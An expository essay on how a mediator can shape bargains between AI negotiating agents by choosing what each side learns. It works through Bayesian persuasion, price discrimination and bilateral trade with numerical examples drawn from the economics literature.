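# Mediated bargaining between AI agents through information design

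## How a mediator can change a bargain by choosing what each side learns

Two parties bargain when both could gain from an agreement but still have to settle whether to make one, and on what terms. The total benefit an agreement creates, however it is divided, is called the surplus, or the gains from trade. A mediator is a third party that communicates with both sides and cannot force either of them to agree. Mediation usually involves calming the parties and suggesting terms, but economists have isolated one part of it that they can analyse exactly, which is the choice of what each side learns. A mediator can change the outcome by committing in advance to a rule for what it will tell each side, without giving orders or paying anyone. Information design is the study of which rule best serves a given purpose when the recipients respond in their own interest.

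The subject has become more practical now that AI agents, programs that negotiate for a person or a firm, bargain over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran among its staff for a week in December 2025. The company's Claude model first interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Their answers went into the instructions of the agents that would represent them, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

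An agent bargaining for its owner knows the owner's limits and may reveal them. One agent looking for a bicycle wrote in its opening post that it had up to $100 for the right one. This revealed little because everyone in that market had the same $100, and the agent bought a folding bike for $65. Between strangers, the same disclosure could lead the buyer to pay more. The owner might not notice a bad deal. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model, which in one case sold the same bike for $38, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

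Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs both numbers to know when to accept, counter or walk away, but a seller's agent that learned the second number would know how far it could push. If the two agents know nothing about each other, however, they may miss a deal that both owners would have liked. Between full disclosure and none, the other side might see a ranking of preferences, or just the fact that a mutually acceptable price exists. Or a mediator alone might see the exact figures and build an agreement from them without passing them on.

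### Messages, beliefs and obedience

In economics, the state is the uncertain fact that matters to the bargain, such as what a second-hand machine is worth to its buyer. The prior is the belief about the state that everyone shares at the outset. A signal policy is a rule, fixed before anyone knows the state, that gives the probability of each message in each state. The policy can be to always report the truth, to never say anything, or to do something in between, such as passing on all the good news and only half of the bad. A recipient who knows the policy and hears a message uses Bayes's rule to revise the prior into a posterior.

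All of this assumes commitment, meaning that the mediator cannot depart from its announced policy once it sees the state. Without commitment, nobody might believe its messages. This is a strong assumption, but it can be realistic. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper behind much of the modern work, gives the examples of schools with a fixed grading policy and clinical trials, whose designs go into a public registry before the first patient enrols.

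Information design differs from ordinary talk in the order of events. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe a designer who first commits to a rule for sending messages. Chance then determines the state, each player learns its private information, the messages go out, and the players act. The designer never has to learn the state, as long as its messages can depend on it. Similarly, a doctor choosing a diagnostic test does not know what the patient has, but the choice of test determines how much the result will reveal.

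Messages could in principle be anything, but each one leads its recipient to some action, so we can treat it as a recommendation to take that action. The policy must then satisfy obedience, meaning that each agent does best by following its recommendation after drawing the right inference from it. Obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities that make up the policy, so a computer can find the best policy by linear programming. This method assumes that when several patterns of play are stable, the agents settle on the one the designer prefers.

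A signal policy cannot change the average belief of a recipient who reasons correctly. If the prior probability of the good state is 30%, the posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, must also average 30%. A policy that sometimes makes a buyer more optimistic must therefore make it more pessimistic at other times. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this is the only restriction, so any collection of posteriors with the right average can come from some signal policy.

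That result means the best policy can be found from a graph of the designer's payoff against the recipient's belief. A policy that splits the prior into two posteriors gives the designer, on average, the height at the prior of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best the designer can do is the height at the prior of the concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that never bends upward and lies nowhere below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the top of it. If the envelope sits above the graph at the prior, sending messages helps, and the posteriors to aim for are the nearest points on either side where the envelope touches the graph. Saying nothing is optimal if the graph never bends upward, and disclosing everything is optimal if it never bends downward.

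### A sale at a fixed price

Suppose an item is worth 100 to a buyer with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7. Parting with it costs the seller 10 either way, and the price is 60. The mediator can see the item's value, but the buyer cannot. With no information, the buyer expects a value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 and won't pay 60. If the mediator discloses everything, the buyer buys only when the item is worth 100, so trade happens with probability 0.3.

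A mediator that wants as much trade as possible can do better. Let it recommend buying whenever the item is good, and also with probability q when the item is bad. A buyer who follows the recommendation gains 40 on a good item and loses 40 on a bad one, so obedience requires

0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × q × 40 ≥ 0, or 12 − 28q ≥ 0.

The largest q that satisfies this is 3/7. Trade then happens with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, twice as often as under full disclosure. Half of the items the mediator recommends are bad, so a recommended item is worth 60 on average, which equals the price. The buyer knows how the policy works. It also knows that 70% of items are bad and that the mediator chose the policy to make it buy, but it still buys 60% of the time. When the mediator recommends not buying, the buyer has good reason to comply, because only bad items get that recommendation.

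The graph gives the same answer. The buyer buys if it assigns the good state a probability of at least 0.5, so a mediator whose payoff is the number of trades gets 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The policy splits the prior into a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6, which average to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers in a courtroom example. A judge initially believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly, and the judge convicts 60% of the time.

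What the parties get out of it is another matter.

| Signal policy | Chance of trade | Buyer's expected surplus | Seller's expected profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Trade-maximising | 0.6 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Moving from full disclosure to the trade-maximising policy raises total surplus by 3 units, but the buyer loses 12 and the seller gains 15. A mediator that served the buyer would have chosen full disclosure. The buyer's surplus is a convex function of its belief, staying at zero up to 0.5 and then rising to 40, so the most the buyer can get is given by the straight line between the graph's endpoints, which has height 12 at the prior. Policies in between trade one party's surplus against the other's at a constant rate, with the buyer getting 12 − 28q and the seller 15 + 35q, where q is the probability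 that the mediator recommends an item when it is bad. If the mediator maximises a weighted sum of the two, it starts recommending bad items as soon as the buyer's share of the weight drops below 5/9. The optimal policy therefore depends on whose objective the mediator serves, and this will also be true when the agents themselves care about inequality.

The 0.6 probability of trade depends on the buyer buying when indifferent, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume. Dropping that assumption changes little. If q is 0.4 instead of 3/7, trade still happens 58% of the time and the buyer has an expected gain of 0.8. The fixed price of 60 matters much more, because the mediator in this example is partly making up for surplus lost at that price. At a price just under 44, a buyer with no information would always buy, and total surplus would reach 34, more than any signal policy can achieve at 60.

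A buyer that can inspect the goods for itself is also harder to influence. Bergemann and Morris show this with a firm considering an investment that gains 0.55 in a good state and loses 1 in an equally likely bad one, and a government that wants it to invest in either case. If the firm has no information of its own about the state, the government can get it to invest every time in the good state and 55% of the time in the bad one. Giving the firm a private clue that is right 60% of the time changes nothing, since the clue is too weak to change the firm's decision by itself. As the clue gets more accurate, the government has less influence over the firm, and it has none once the firm knows the state.

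A mediator must also decide whether to tell both sides the same thing. In a version of the investment game with two firms, Bergemann and Morris find that the better choice depends on how each firm's investment affects the other. If each gains a little when the other invests too, the government should send both the same message, because a firm told to invest then knows that the other has been told to do so as well, which makes it more willing to follow the recommendation. If each loses a little from the other's investment, private messages work better, and the government arranges them so that both firms invest together as rarely as possible in the bad state.

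### What the mediator knows and what it may do

The mediator in the sale is an informed mediator because it saw the item for itself. An uninformed mediator knows only what the agents report to it, so it must also satisfy incentive compatibility, meaning that each agent does best by reporting its private information truthfully.

That condition can prevent trade entirely. In the sale example, the seller might know the item's quality while the mediator has to ask. The seller earns 50 from a trade whether the item is good or bad, so it will give whichever report makes a recommendation to buy more likely. It will report honestly only if both reports lead to that recommendation equally often. But then the buyer learns nothing about quality from the recommendation, still values the item at 44, and refuses to pay 60. No trade happens, whereas a mediator that knew the quality could bring about trade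 60% of the time.

Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, ask how general this kind of failure is. They study firms that compete on price rather than bargain, each of which would like the others to charge more. The mediator commits to a rule, collects private reports and sends back private recommendations. It has to guard against a double deviation, in which a firm lies and then ignores its recommendation. If the firms' private information concerns their costs, no informative communication is possible, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge a high price but has a thin margin, so it gains less than a low-cost firm does when rivals raise their prices. To keep the reports honest, the mediator would have to treat rivals' prices in a way that is incompatible with the prices the firms would then want to set.

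When firms have private information about demand, however, a mediator can help if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator encourages honest reports by sometimes revealing when every firm has reported demand below some cutoff. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals but learns something about them, while a firm that reports high demand faces higher prices from its rivals and learns nothing extra.

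When such communication works, every firm does at least as well as it would without communication, whatever the level of demand. But Dai and Merotto find that whenever sharing information could raise the firms' combined payoff, the need to elicit truthful reports keeps that payoff strictly below what a mediator could achieve without that constraint. Whether outsiders should want firms to communicate this way is a separate question. Part of the motivation for their work is software like RealPage's, which combined private data from competing landlords to recommend apartment rents.

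A mediator can be useful even when there is no hidden fact to reveal. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two owners must each choose a format for their AI negotiators' messages, either free-form language or a structured protocol. If the formats match, one owner gets 5 and the other gets 3, and the format determines who gets the 5. If the formats differ, both get −2. When the owners randomise independently, their expected payoffs total 11/6 in the only equilibrium that treats them alike. A mediator that tosses a fair coin and recommends the same format to both raises the expected total to 8, or 4 each. Neither owner will disobey, because each knows that the other has received the same recommendation and that choosing a different format would leave both with −2.

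Computer scientists often use the word "mediator" for something with more power than any of these. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a benevolent entity that can act only for agents that agree to it. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this helps. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A mediator can offer to play on their behalf, cooperating for both if both sign up and defecting for a player who signs up alone. Signing up is then safe, and if both players do it, neither can defect. Ivanov and colleagues train such a mediator alongside learning agents. Its goal is to maximize total welfare, subject to constraints that give the agents an incentive to use it.

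*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which language-model agents propose mediator designs, vote on them, and then decide trade by trade whether to delegate. If both sides delegate, the mediator executes the trade and neither can defect. If only one does, the mediator follows the winning design's rule for that case, and the other side acts freely. The agents are told in their instructions that cancelling the trade when only one side has delegated protects that side from exploitation, but may also discourage agents from using the mediator. A mediator that only sends messages cannot offer this protection, because the agents keep control of their own moves.

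Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediating earlier, before the agents start talking. They argue that owners already play a game when they choose which model and tools to deploy, and that this choice can go wrong by itself. In their example, two owners pick agents for a contract negotiation, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Acting in their own interest, both owners choose cheap models, the tool is switched on, and each owner gets a payoff of 3.90. Stronger models without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The owner who lost the tool gets 3.85, slightly less than before, while the other gets 4.62, so this example also raises the question of whose objective counts.

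*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026 revision) adds a case built from recorded bargaining between language models. Each of two owners picks one of 13 models, and the payoffs are averages over dozens of bargaining environments. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models raises total welfare at the equilibrium by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers that pay out only if both owners follow the recommendation, raises welfare by about 30%, with expected voucher payments of about a tenth of the original welfare. The models are old, and the percentages would surely differ with current ones. The 11% gain also depends on the platform leaving one weak Gemini model, gemini-1.5-flash, out of the catalogue. If that model is available, there is a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it and welfare falls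 below its original level.

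## A sale in which the mediator knows what the item is worth

When the price was fixed at 60, the mediator could affect whether the buyer bought but not what it paid. Most sellers set their own prices, and a seller that knows the signal policy will take it into account when choosing a price. Suppose a seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to one buyer. The item costs the seller nothing and is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the buyer, each with probability 1/3. Trade is always worthwhile, so the two can share an average surplus of at most 2, the item's average value to the buyer.

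If the buyer knows the value and the seller knows only the probabilities, a price of 1 always leads to a sale and earns the seller 1. A price of 2 leads to a sale two times in three, for an expected revenue of 4/3, and a price of 3 leads to a sale one time in three, for an expected revenue of 1. The seller therefore charges 2. The buyer's expected surplus is 1/3, all of it from the case where the item is worth 3. Another 1/3 in expected surplus is lost because a buyer with value 1 doesn't buy.

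An informed mediator can improve on this for the buyer, and how far depends on whom it is able to inform.

### Informing the seller

If the mediator tells the seller the exact value, the seller charges that price and takes the whole 2. But *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) showed that a mediator can instead give the seller information that leaves the seller's profit unchanged and passes all of the recovered surplus to the buyer.

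In the example, three messages are enough. When the value is 1, the mediator always sends message A. When the value is 2, the mediator sends A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. When the value is 3, the mediator sends A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Bayes's rule gives the seller the following beliefs.

| Message | How often | Chances of value 1, 2, 3 | Revenue at price 1, 2, 3 | Price charged |
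|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/6 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1/6 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2 |

After each message, no price earns the seller more than the lowest value still possible. If the seller charges that price, the buyer always buys and no surplus is lost. The seller earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 = 4/3, the same as before. After message A, the buyer gains 1 with probability 1/6 and 2 with probability 1/3, or 5/6 on average. After B it gains 2/3 on average, and after C it gains nothing. The buyer's expected surplus is 2/3 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 2/3 = 2/3, twice what it was without the mediator.

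No policy of this kind can do better for the buyer. The seller can always ignore the messages and charge 2, so it never earns less than 4/3, and the total never exceeds 2. Bergemann and colleagues proved that these two limits and the buyer's freedom to refuse are the only restrictions, so the possible outcomes form a triangle. At one corner the seller gets 2 and the buyer nothing. At another the seller gets 4/3 and the buyer 2/3. At the third the seller gets 4/3, the buyer gets nothing, and 2/3 is lost. The same three messages can produce this last outcome if the seller charges 3 after A and B, where it is indifferent between prices.

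A lot depends on how the seller breaks ties, but a small change to the policy removes the problem. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, describe a policy that needs only two messages here. The mediator says "low" whenever the value is 1 and half the time when it is 2 or 3, and otherwise says "high". After "low", the seller earns the same from charging 1 or 2 and less from charging 3. After "high", the seller strictly prefers to charge 2. The buyer again gets 2/3 if the seller charges 1 after "low". If the mediator says "low" for 49% of the higher values instead of half, the seller strictly prefers to charge 1 after "low", and the buyer still gets 0.66.

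Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a gap in the original proof that any policy like this can be shortened by merging all the messages that lead to the same price. Two merged messages can leave the seller with identical beliefs but be meant to produce different prices, and the original definitions do not distinguish them. Attaching a recommended price to each message closes the gap, and the triangle is unaffected.

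The three-message policy is better than the two-message policy for a buyer with value 3, which gains 5/3 on average instead of 3/2, but worse for a buyer with value 2, which gains 1/3 instead of 1/2. A buyer with value 1 gains nothing under either policy, since it never pays less than 1. No buyer does worse than it would without the mediator.

The mediator must observe the buyer's value directly. If it had to ask, a buyer with value 3 would claim a value of 1 to guarantee the low price, gaining 2 instead of 5/3 or 3/2. Bergemann and colleagues noted this incentive in the 2013 version, where they imagine an internet company that holds data on consumers and wants to help them.

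Such a company would estimate values from data, with some error. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Cummings, Devanur and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the 1-2-3 example. The mediator's reading is right with some probability, and when it is wrong, the other two values are equally likely. At 49% accuracy, no signal policy changes the price. Even if the mediator singled out the cases where it read a 1, the seller would sell 51% of the time at a price of 2 and earn 1.02 on average, more than the 1 it would earn by charging 1. At 80% accuracy, segmentation can help the buyer again, and the most the buyer can get is 0.625, close to the 0.667 possible with perfect readings.

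### Informing only the buyer

Suppose that the buyer starts out knowing no more about the item's value than the seller does, and that the mediator can send messages only to the buyer. The seller knows the signal policy but not the message. With no messages, the buyer expects a value of 2, the seller charges 2, and the buyer gets no surplus. If the mediator reveals the value, we are back to a price of 2 and a surplus of 1/3 for the buyer. The buyer does much better if the mediator reveals only some information about the value.

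Suppose the mediator tells the buyer "low" if the item's value is 1, "high" if it is 3, and tosses a coin to choose between the two messages if it is 2. A buyer that hears "low" expects a value of 4/3, and one that hears "high" expects 8/3. The seller can charge 4/3 and always sell, or charge 8/3 and sell half the time. Either price earns it 4/3 on average. At the lower price, the buyer gains 2/3 on average, the most it could get from any policy for informing the seller.

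More messages can lower the price further. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) worked out the best policy for the buyer in general. Since the buyer compares the price with the item's expected value, only the distribution of those expected values matters. Under the best policy, they follow an equal-revenue distribution, in which the chance of a sale is inversely proportional to the price, so the seller gains nothing by asking for more.

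In the 1-2-3 example, the buyer's expected value should be at least x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 up to e, which is about 2.72. The distribution function is 1 − 1/x on [1, e), and the expected value equals e with the remaining probability of 1/e. Any price p in this range earns the seller p × 1/p = 1 on average. The seller charges 1, the buyer always buys, and each gets an average of 1.

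A signal policy can produce this distribution if two conditions hold. First, the average must equal the prior average, and it does, since 1 plus the integral of 1/x from 1 to e is 2. Second, the expected values must be no more spread out than the true values, because a message can't tell the buyer more than the true value would. This means that, up to any x, the area under the distribution function of the true values must be at least the area under that of the expected values. Between the ends of the range, this condition comes closest to failing at x = 2, where the areas are 0.333 and 0.307. So the policy is feasible, and no other policy can do better, since the buyer never expects a value below 1 and the seller can always earn 1 by charging 1.

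At the price the seller charges, the buyer buys no matter which message it receives. The messages help the buyer because some of them would lead it to refuse a higher price, so the seller keeps the price low. In an example from Roesler and Szentes, the item's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer is fully informed, the price is 0.5, and on average the buyer gains 0.125 and the seller 0.25. Under the policy that is best for the buyer, the price is about 0.20 and the buyer gains about 0.30 on average, even though it sometimes pays more than the item turns out to be worth.

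The mediator can help the buyer only if the seller knows how much the buyer can learn. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies a buyer that can privately buy any information it likes. As the cost of information goes to zero, the outcome approaches the worst of the equilibria possible when learning is free. A mediator that publicly commits to a policy can therefore help even a buyer that could have learned the same things alone.

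### When neither side knows and the mediator can inform both

The mediator has the most freedom when neither side knows the item's value and the mediator can message both sides before and after the offer. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) analyses this case. The mediator sees the value and recommends an offer to the seller. After seeing the seller's actual offer, it recommends that the buyer accept or reject it. The paper introduces this mediator as a mathematical device for finding every outcome that some flow of information could produce, but a real mediator with the same knowledge could follow the same rules.

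Suppose offers come in steps of 0.01. The buyer can always refuse, so it never gets less than 0. The buyer and seller together never get more than 2. The seller can always get 0.99, because the item is worth at least 1 and the buyer will accept that price whatever it believes. Makris and Renou proved that every outcome within these limits is possible. The outcomes again form a triangle, and a simple set of recommendations reaches each corner.

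- **The buyer gets 1.01 and the seller 0.99.** The mediator tells the seller to offer 0.99 whatever the value is. It tells the buyer to accept that or less and to reject anything higher.
- **The seller gets 2 and the buyer nothing.** The mediator tells the seller to ask for the exact value, and tells the buyer to accept any offer up to the value and reject any offer above it.
- **The seller gets 0.99 and the buyer nothing.** The mediator tells the seller to ask for 2. It tells the buyer to accept with probability 0.495 and to reject otherwise, regardless of the value. The buyer expects a value of 2 either way, so it is willing to comply. About half of the surplus is lost.

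At the first corner, the seller will be tempted to ask for more than 0.99, so the buyer has to be willing to refuse. Its willingness depends on what it believes after an unexpected offer. Bayes's rule can't determine that belief, because the offer had probability zero. Makris and Renou let the buyer believe that the value must be 1, which makes it right to refuse any higher price. The third corner requires the same pessimism about unexpected offers.

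This is hard to justify. The seller was told to offer 0.99 whatever the item's value, so it has learned nothing about the value that a higher offer could reveal. A buyer that kept its original beliefs would expect a value of 2 and accept an offer of 1.99. The seller would anticipate this and ignore the recommendation. Makris and Renou acknowledge that their definition of equilibrium does not rule out a party inferring from another's action something the other could not have known.

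Kartik and Zhong (2023), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, get around this by giving the seller some information. In their simplest construction, the seller learns whether the value is the lowest possible one and the buyer learns nothing. The seller asks for the same low price in both cases, and if it asks for more, the buyer concludes that the seller has seen the lowest value. That inference is possible but not very natural, since the seller would gain just as much from a higher price if the value were high. Another version, with richer, imperfectly correlated signals, satisfies a stricter test of which beliefs are reasonable. An odd implication for privacy is that a buyer is sometimes best off when the seller knows something about the buyer's value that the buyer does not.

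The mediator can also deter high offers without relying on strangely pessimistic beliefs, by telling the buyer something true after seeing the offer. Libgober and Mu (2023), in *Coasian Dynamics under Informational Robustness*, describe the disclosure that reduces sales the most. The mediator reveals only whether the value is above or below a threshold, which it picks so that the average value below the threshold equals the price. A buyer that hears "below" is indifferent and doesn't buy. If the seller asks for 1.5, for example, the mediator sets the threshold between 2 and 3. Values 1 and 2 average 1.5, so only a buyer with value 3 buys, and the seller earns 0.5. The most the seller can earn from any price above 1 is about 0.70, so it does better to charge 1.

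In the 1-2-3 example, informing only the buyer already gets the buyer as much as any policy could, apart from the last 0.01. The differences appear when high values are more common. Suppose the chances of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the average value is 2.7. The table gives the most the buyer can get in each case, ignoring the last 0.01.

| What the mediator can do | Equal chances | Chances 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
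|---|---|---|
| Inform the seller, when the buyer knows the value | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Inform only the buyer, before the offer | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Also inform the buyer after the offer, with no inference from the price | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Rely on pessimistic beliefs after a high offer | 1.00 | 1.70 |

The second row follows from the equal-revenue distribution. For the seller to earn at most π, the chance that the buyer expects a value of at least x can't exceed π/x. Adding up these chances up to the highest value, 3, gives the largest average value compatible with π, which is π + π ln(3/π). For an average of 2.7, π must be at least 1.76, leaving 0.94 for the buyer. In the third row, the seller can earn 1.40 by charging about 2.05, whatever the mediator then discloses, because too few items are worth less than that. So in this market, the buyer gets 0.40 of its 1.70 only because of beliefs that it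 has no particular reason to hold.

### If the mediator has the probabilities wrong

All but one of these policies depend on the prior. Suppose the mediator believes the three values are equally likely, but the seller and buyer know that the true chances are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35.

The first example is the two-message policy for informing the seller, in which the mediator says "low" for every value of 1 and for half of the others. The "low" message now includes slightly too many high values. Counted across all buyers, charging 1 after "low" earns 0.65 and charging 2 earns 0.70, so the seller charges 2 after both messages. The buyer gets 0.35, but a mediator with the right probabilities could have got it 0.65.

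The two-message policy for informing only the buyer does even worse. The low price would now be about 1.37, but at the high price of 2.67 the item sells 52.5% of the time and earns 1.40 on average, so the seller switches to the high price and the buyer gains nothing.

Both failures have the same cause. A policy that is best for the buyer makes the seller indifferent between a low price and a high one, so a small error can lead the seller to choose the high price. A mediator that is unsure of the prior should leave a margin for error. If it informs the seller and says "low" only 40% of the time when the value is higher, the policy works under both sets of probabilities. The buyer gets 0.63 if the probabilities are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and 0.60 if they are equal. In each case, that is less than 0.07 below what the buyer would get from the best policy for those probabilities.

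Cummings and colleagues study the same danger when the mediator and the seller know the distribution only through samples. They show that for some distributions, no fixed number of samples is enough to guarantee a given accuracy. This happens when one price almost always sells and another almost never does, yet both earn nearly the same. For a better-behaved class of distributions, they give an algorithm that needs a manageable number of samples and includes this kind of slack.

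The exception is the policy that relies on pessimistic beliefs, in which the mediator recommends 0.99 whatever the item's value. The mediator only needs to know that the item is never worth less than 1. This policy requires the least knowledge from the mediator, but it also depends the most on the buyer holding beliefs that support it.

Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, asks which outcomes are possible for someone who knows only that the buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3. If the buyer is informed and the seller earns 4/3, the buyer can get at most 7/9 in any such market, compared with 2/3 when the values are equally likely. The buyer can get 7/9 when the values 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. If the seller's profit can vary too, the buyer's maximum is 5/6, in a market with the same mix of values as message A. The seller is already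 willing to charge 1 in that market, so the buyer doesn't need a mediator. These figures can help a regulator judge how much is at stake, but they don't determine which policy a mediator should choose.

### When saying nothing is best

In these sales the two sides bargain over money, so a higher price always hurts the buyer. When they bargain over a policy, both may want to move in the same direction but disagree about how far. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a proposer that wants a policy of 1 and a second party that can veto the proposal and keep the status quo of 0. Neither knows the second party's ideal policy, θ. The proposer chooses what both will learn about θ, so here the information serves the proposer.

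Each side loses more the further the outcome is from its ideal, and the second party's loss is the square of that distance. The second party accepts a proposal only if the proposal is at most twice its expected θ. When θ is never negative, the proposer does best to disclose nothing. News that θ is high would let the proposer propose more, and news that θ is low would force it to propose less. Because the proposer dislikes being far from its ideal more than it likes being close, it prefers the proposal that the average θ allows.

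Disclosure becomes worthwhile if the second party might want to move the other way. In one example, the proposer's loss is also quadratic, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between a lower limit and 1. If the limit is −0.2, the expected θ is 0.4. The proposer discloses nothing, proposes 0.8, and has a loss of 0.04. Revealing θ to both sides would raise its expected loss to 0.31.

If the lower limit is −1, the expected θ is 0, so silence leaves the status quo in place and the proposer's loss is 1. The mediator does best by revealing only whether θ is above −1/3. This is true two times in three, and the second party then accepts a proposal of 2/3. Otherwise the status quo stays. The proposer's expected loss is 0.41, compared with 0.58 if both sides learn θ exactly. In this example, silence is best whenever the lower limit is −1/3 or higher.

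## Two sides who learn their own values step by step

In the sales so far, the item was always worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Often the two sides have to find out whether it is before they trade. Suppose an item is worth s to its owner and b to a possible buyer, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Trade creates a gain of b − s if b is higher and destroys value if b is lower. If the item changed hands exactly when b was higher, the two sides would trade half the time and gain 1/3 on average when they did, for an expected gain of 1/6. Economists call this ideal outcome the first best.

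### Why ordinary bargaining falls short

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when each side knows its own value but not the other's, no bargaining procedure can reach the first best if participation is voluntary and no outsider adds money. The theorem requires the two values to be independent, their ranges to overlap, and every value within each range to be possible. It applies to any set of rules, because a mediator could reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game by asking each side for its value and working out how the game would have gone.

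The obstacle is that a buyer can understate its value for the item, and a seller can overstate its own. A buyer will be honest only if its expected payoff rises with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of getting the item. Economists call this payoff an information rent. At the first best, a buyer with value b gets the item with probability b, so its expected payoff must be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. The seller also needs 1/6, for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

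Without a subsidy, the best rule in this example is to trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The two sides then trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and their expected gain is 9/64, or 27/32 (about 84%) of the first best. A simple game achieves this by having each side name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller names 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer names 2b/3 + 1/12. A buyer with value 0.6 therefore offers 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks for 0.52, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. A mediator that collected the values and applied the 1/4 rule would have to refuse this trade knowing that it was beneficial, and not every mediator can commit to that.

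The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party no matter how much money it already has. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse or their wealth affects their choices enough.

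### Telling each side less about its own value

A mediator that controls how the two sides learn their values can reduce their information rents by telling them less. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, designs the messages and the trading rule together. Each side gets one message about its own value, and the trading rule depends on which messages the two sides say they received.

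In the uniform example, under the best policy with two messages per side, the buyer learns only whether b is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether s is above 2/3. A buyer that learns b is above 1/3 expects a value of 2/3, and a seller that learns s is below 2/3 expects a value of 1/3. Both will accept a price of 1/2, and they trade 4/9 of the time. The expected gain is 4/9 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 4/27, or 89% of the first best.

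Some of these trades are mistakes, as when a buyer with value 0.4 buys from a seller with value 0.6. The two-message policy leads to the wrong decision one time in six, counting both these bad trades and the worthwhile trades that don't happen. The 1/4 rule never leads to a bad trade, but it rules out so many good ones that the decision is wrong 22% of the time. The average loss per error is about 0.11 under the two-message policy and 0.12 under the 1/4 rule.

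A coarse partition divides the possible values into a few intervals and tells a party only which interval its value is in. This works because it limits the lies the party can tell. Buyers with values of 0.4 and 0.9 receive the same message here, so they expect the same value and behave the same way. The second buyer doesn't know that its value is higher, so the rules don't have to reward it for admitting this. Schottmüller shows that whenever two messages lead to the same chance of trade, merging them leaves the gains unchanged and lowers the rents. For any limit on the number of messages, the best policy is a partition of this kind.

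With three messages per side, the buyer learns whether b is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.6, or above 0.6. The seller learns whether s is below 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.8, or above 0.8. A top buyer trades with a bottom or middle seller, and a middle buyer trades only with a bottom seller. One price can't work for all these pairs, since a middle buyer expects a value of 0.4 and a middle seller expects 0.6. The mediator could set a price of 0.38 for a middle buyer and a bottom seller, 0.62 for a top buyer and a middle seller, and 0.5 for a top buyer and a bottom seller. A top buyer that pretended to be a middle one would pay a bottom seller less but could no longer buy from a middle seller, and would do slightly worse overall.

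| What each side knows about its own value | Trading rule | Expected total gain | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 75% |
| Everything | The best possible | 0.141 | 84% |
| Which of two intervals it is in | Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Which of three intervals it is in | Price depends on reports | 0.160 | 96% |
| Which of four intervals it is in | Price depends on reports | 0.163 | 97.5% |

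Allowing more than four messages did not improve the result in Schottmüller's numerical search.

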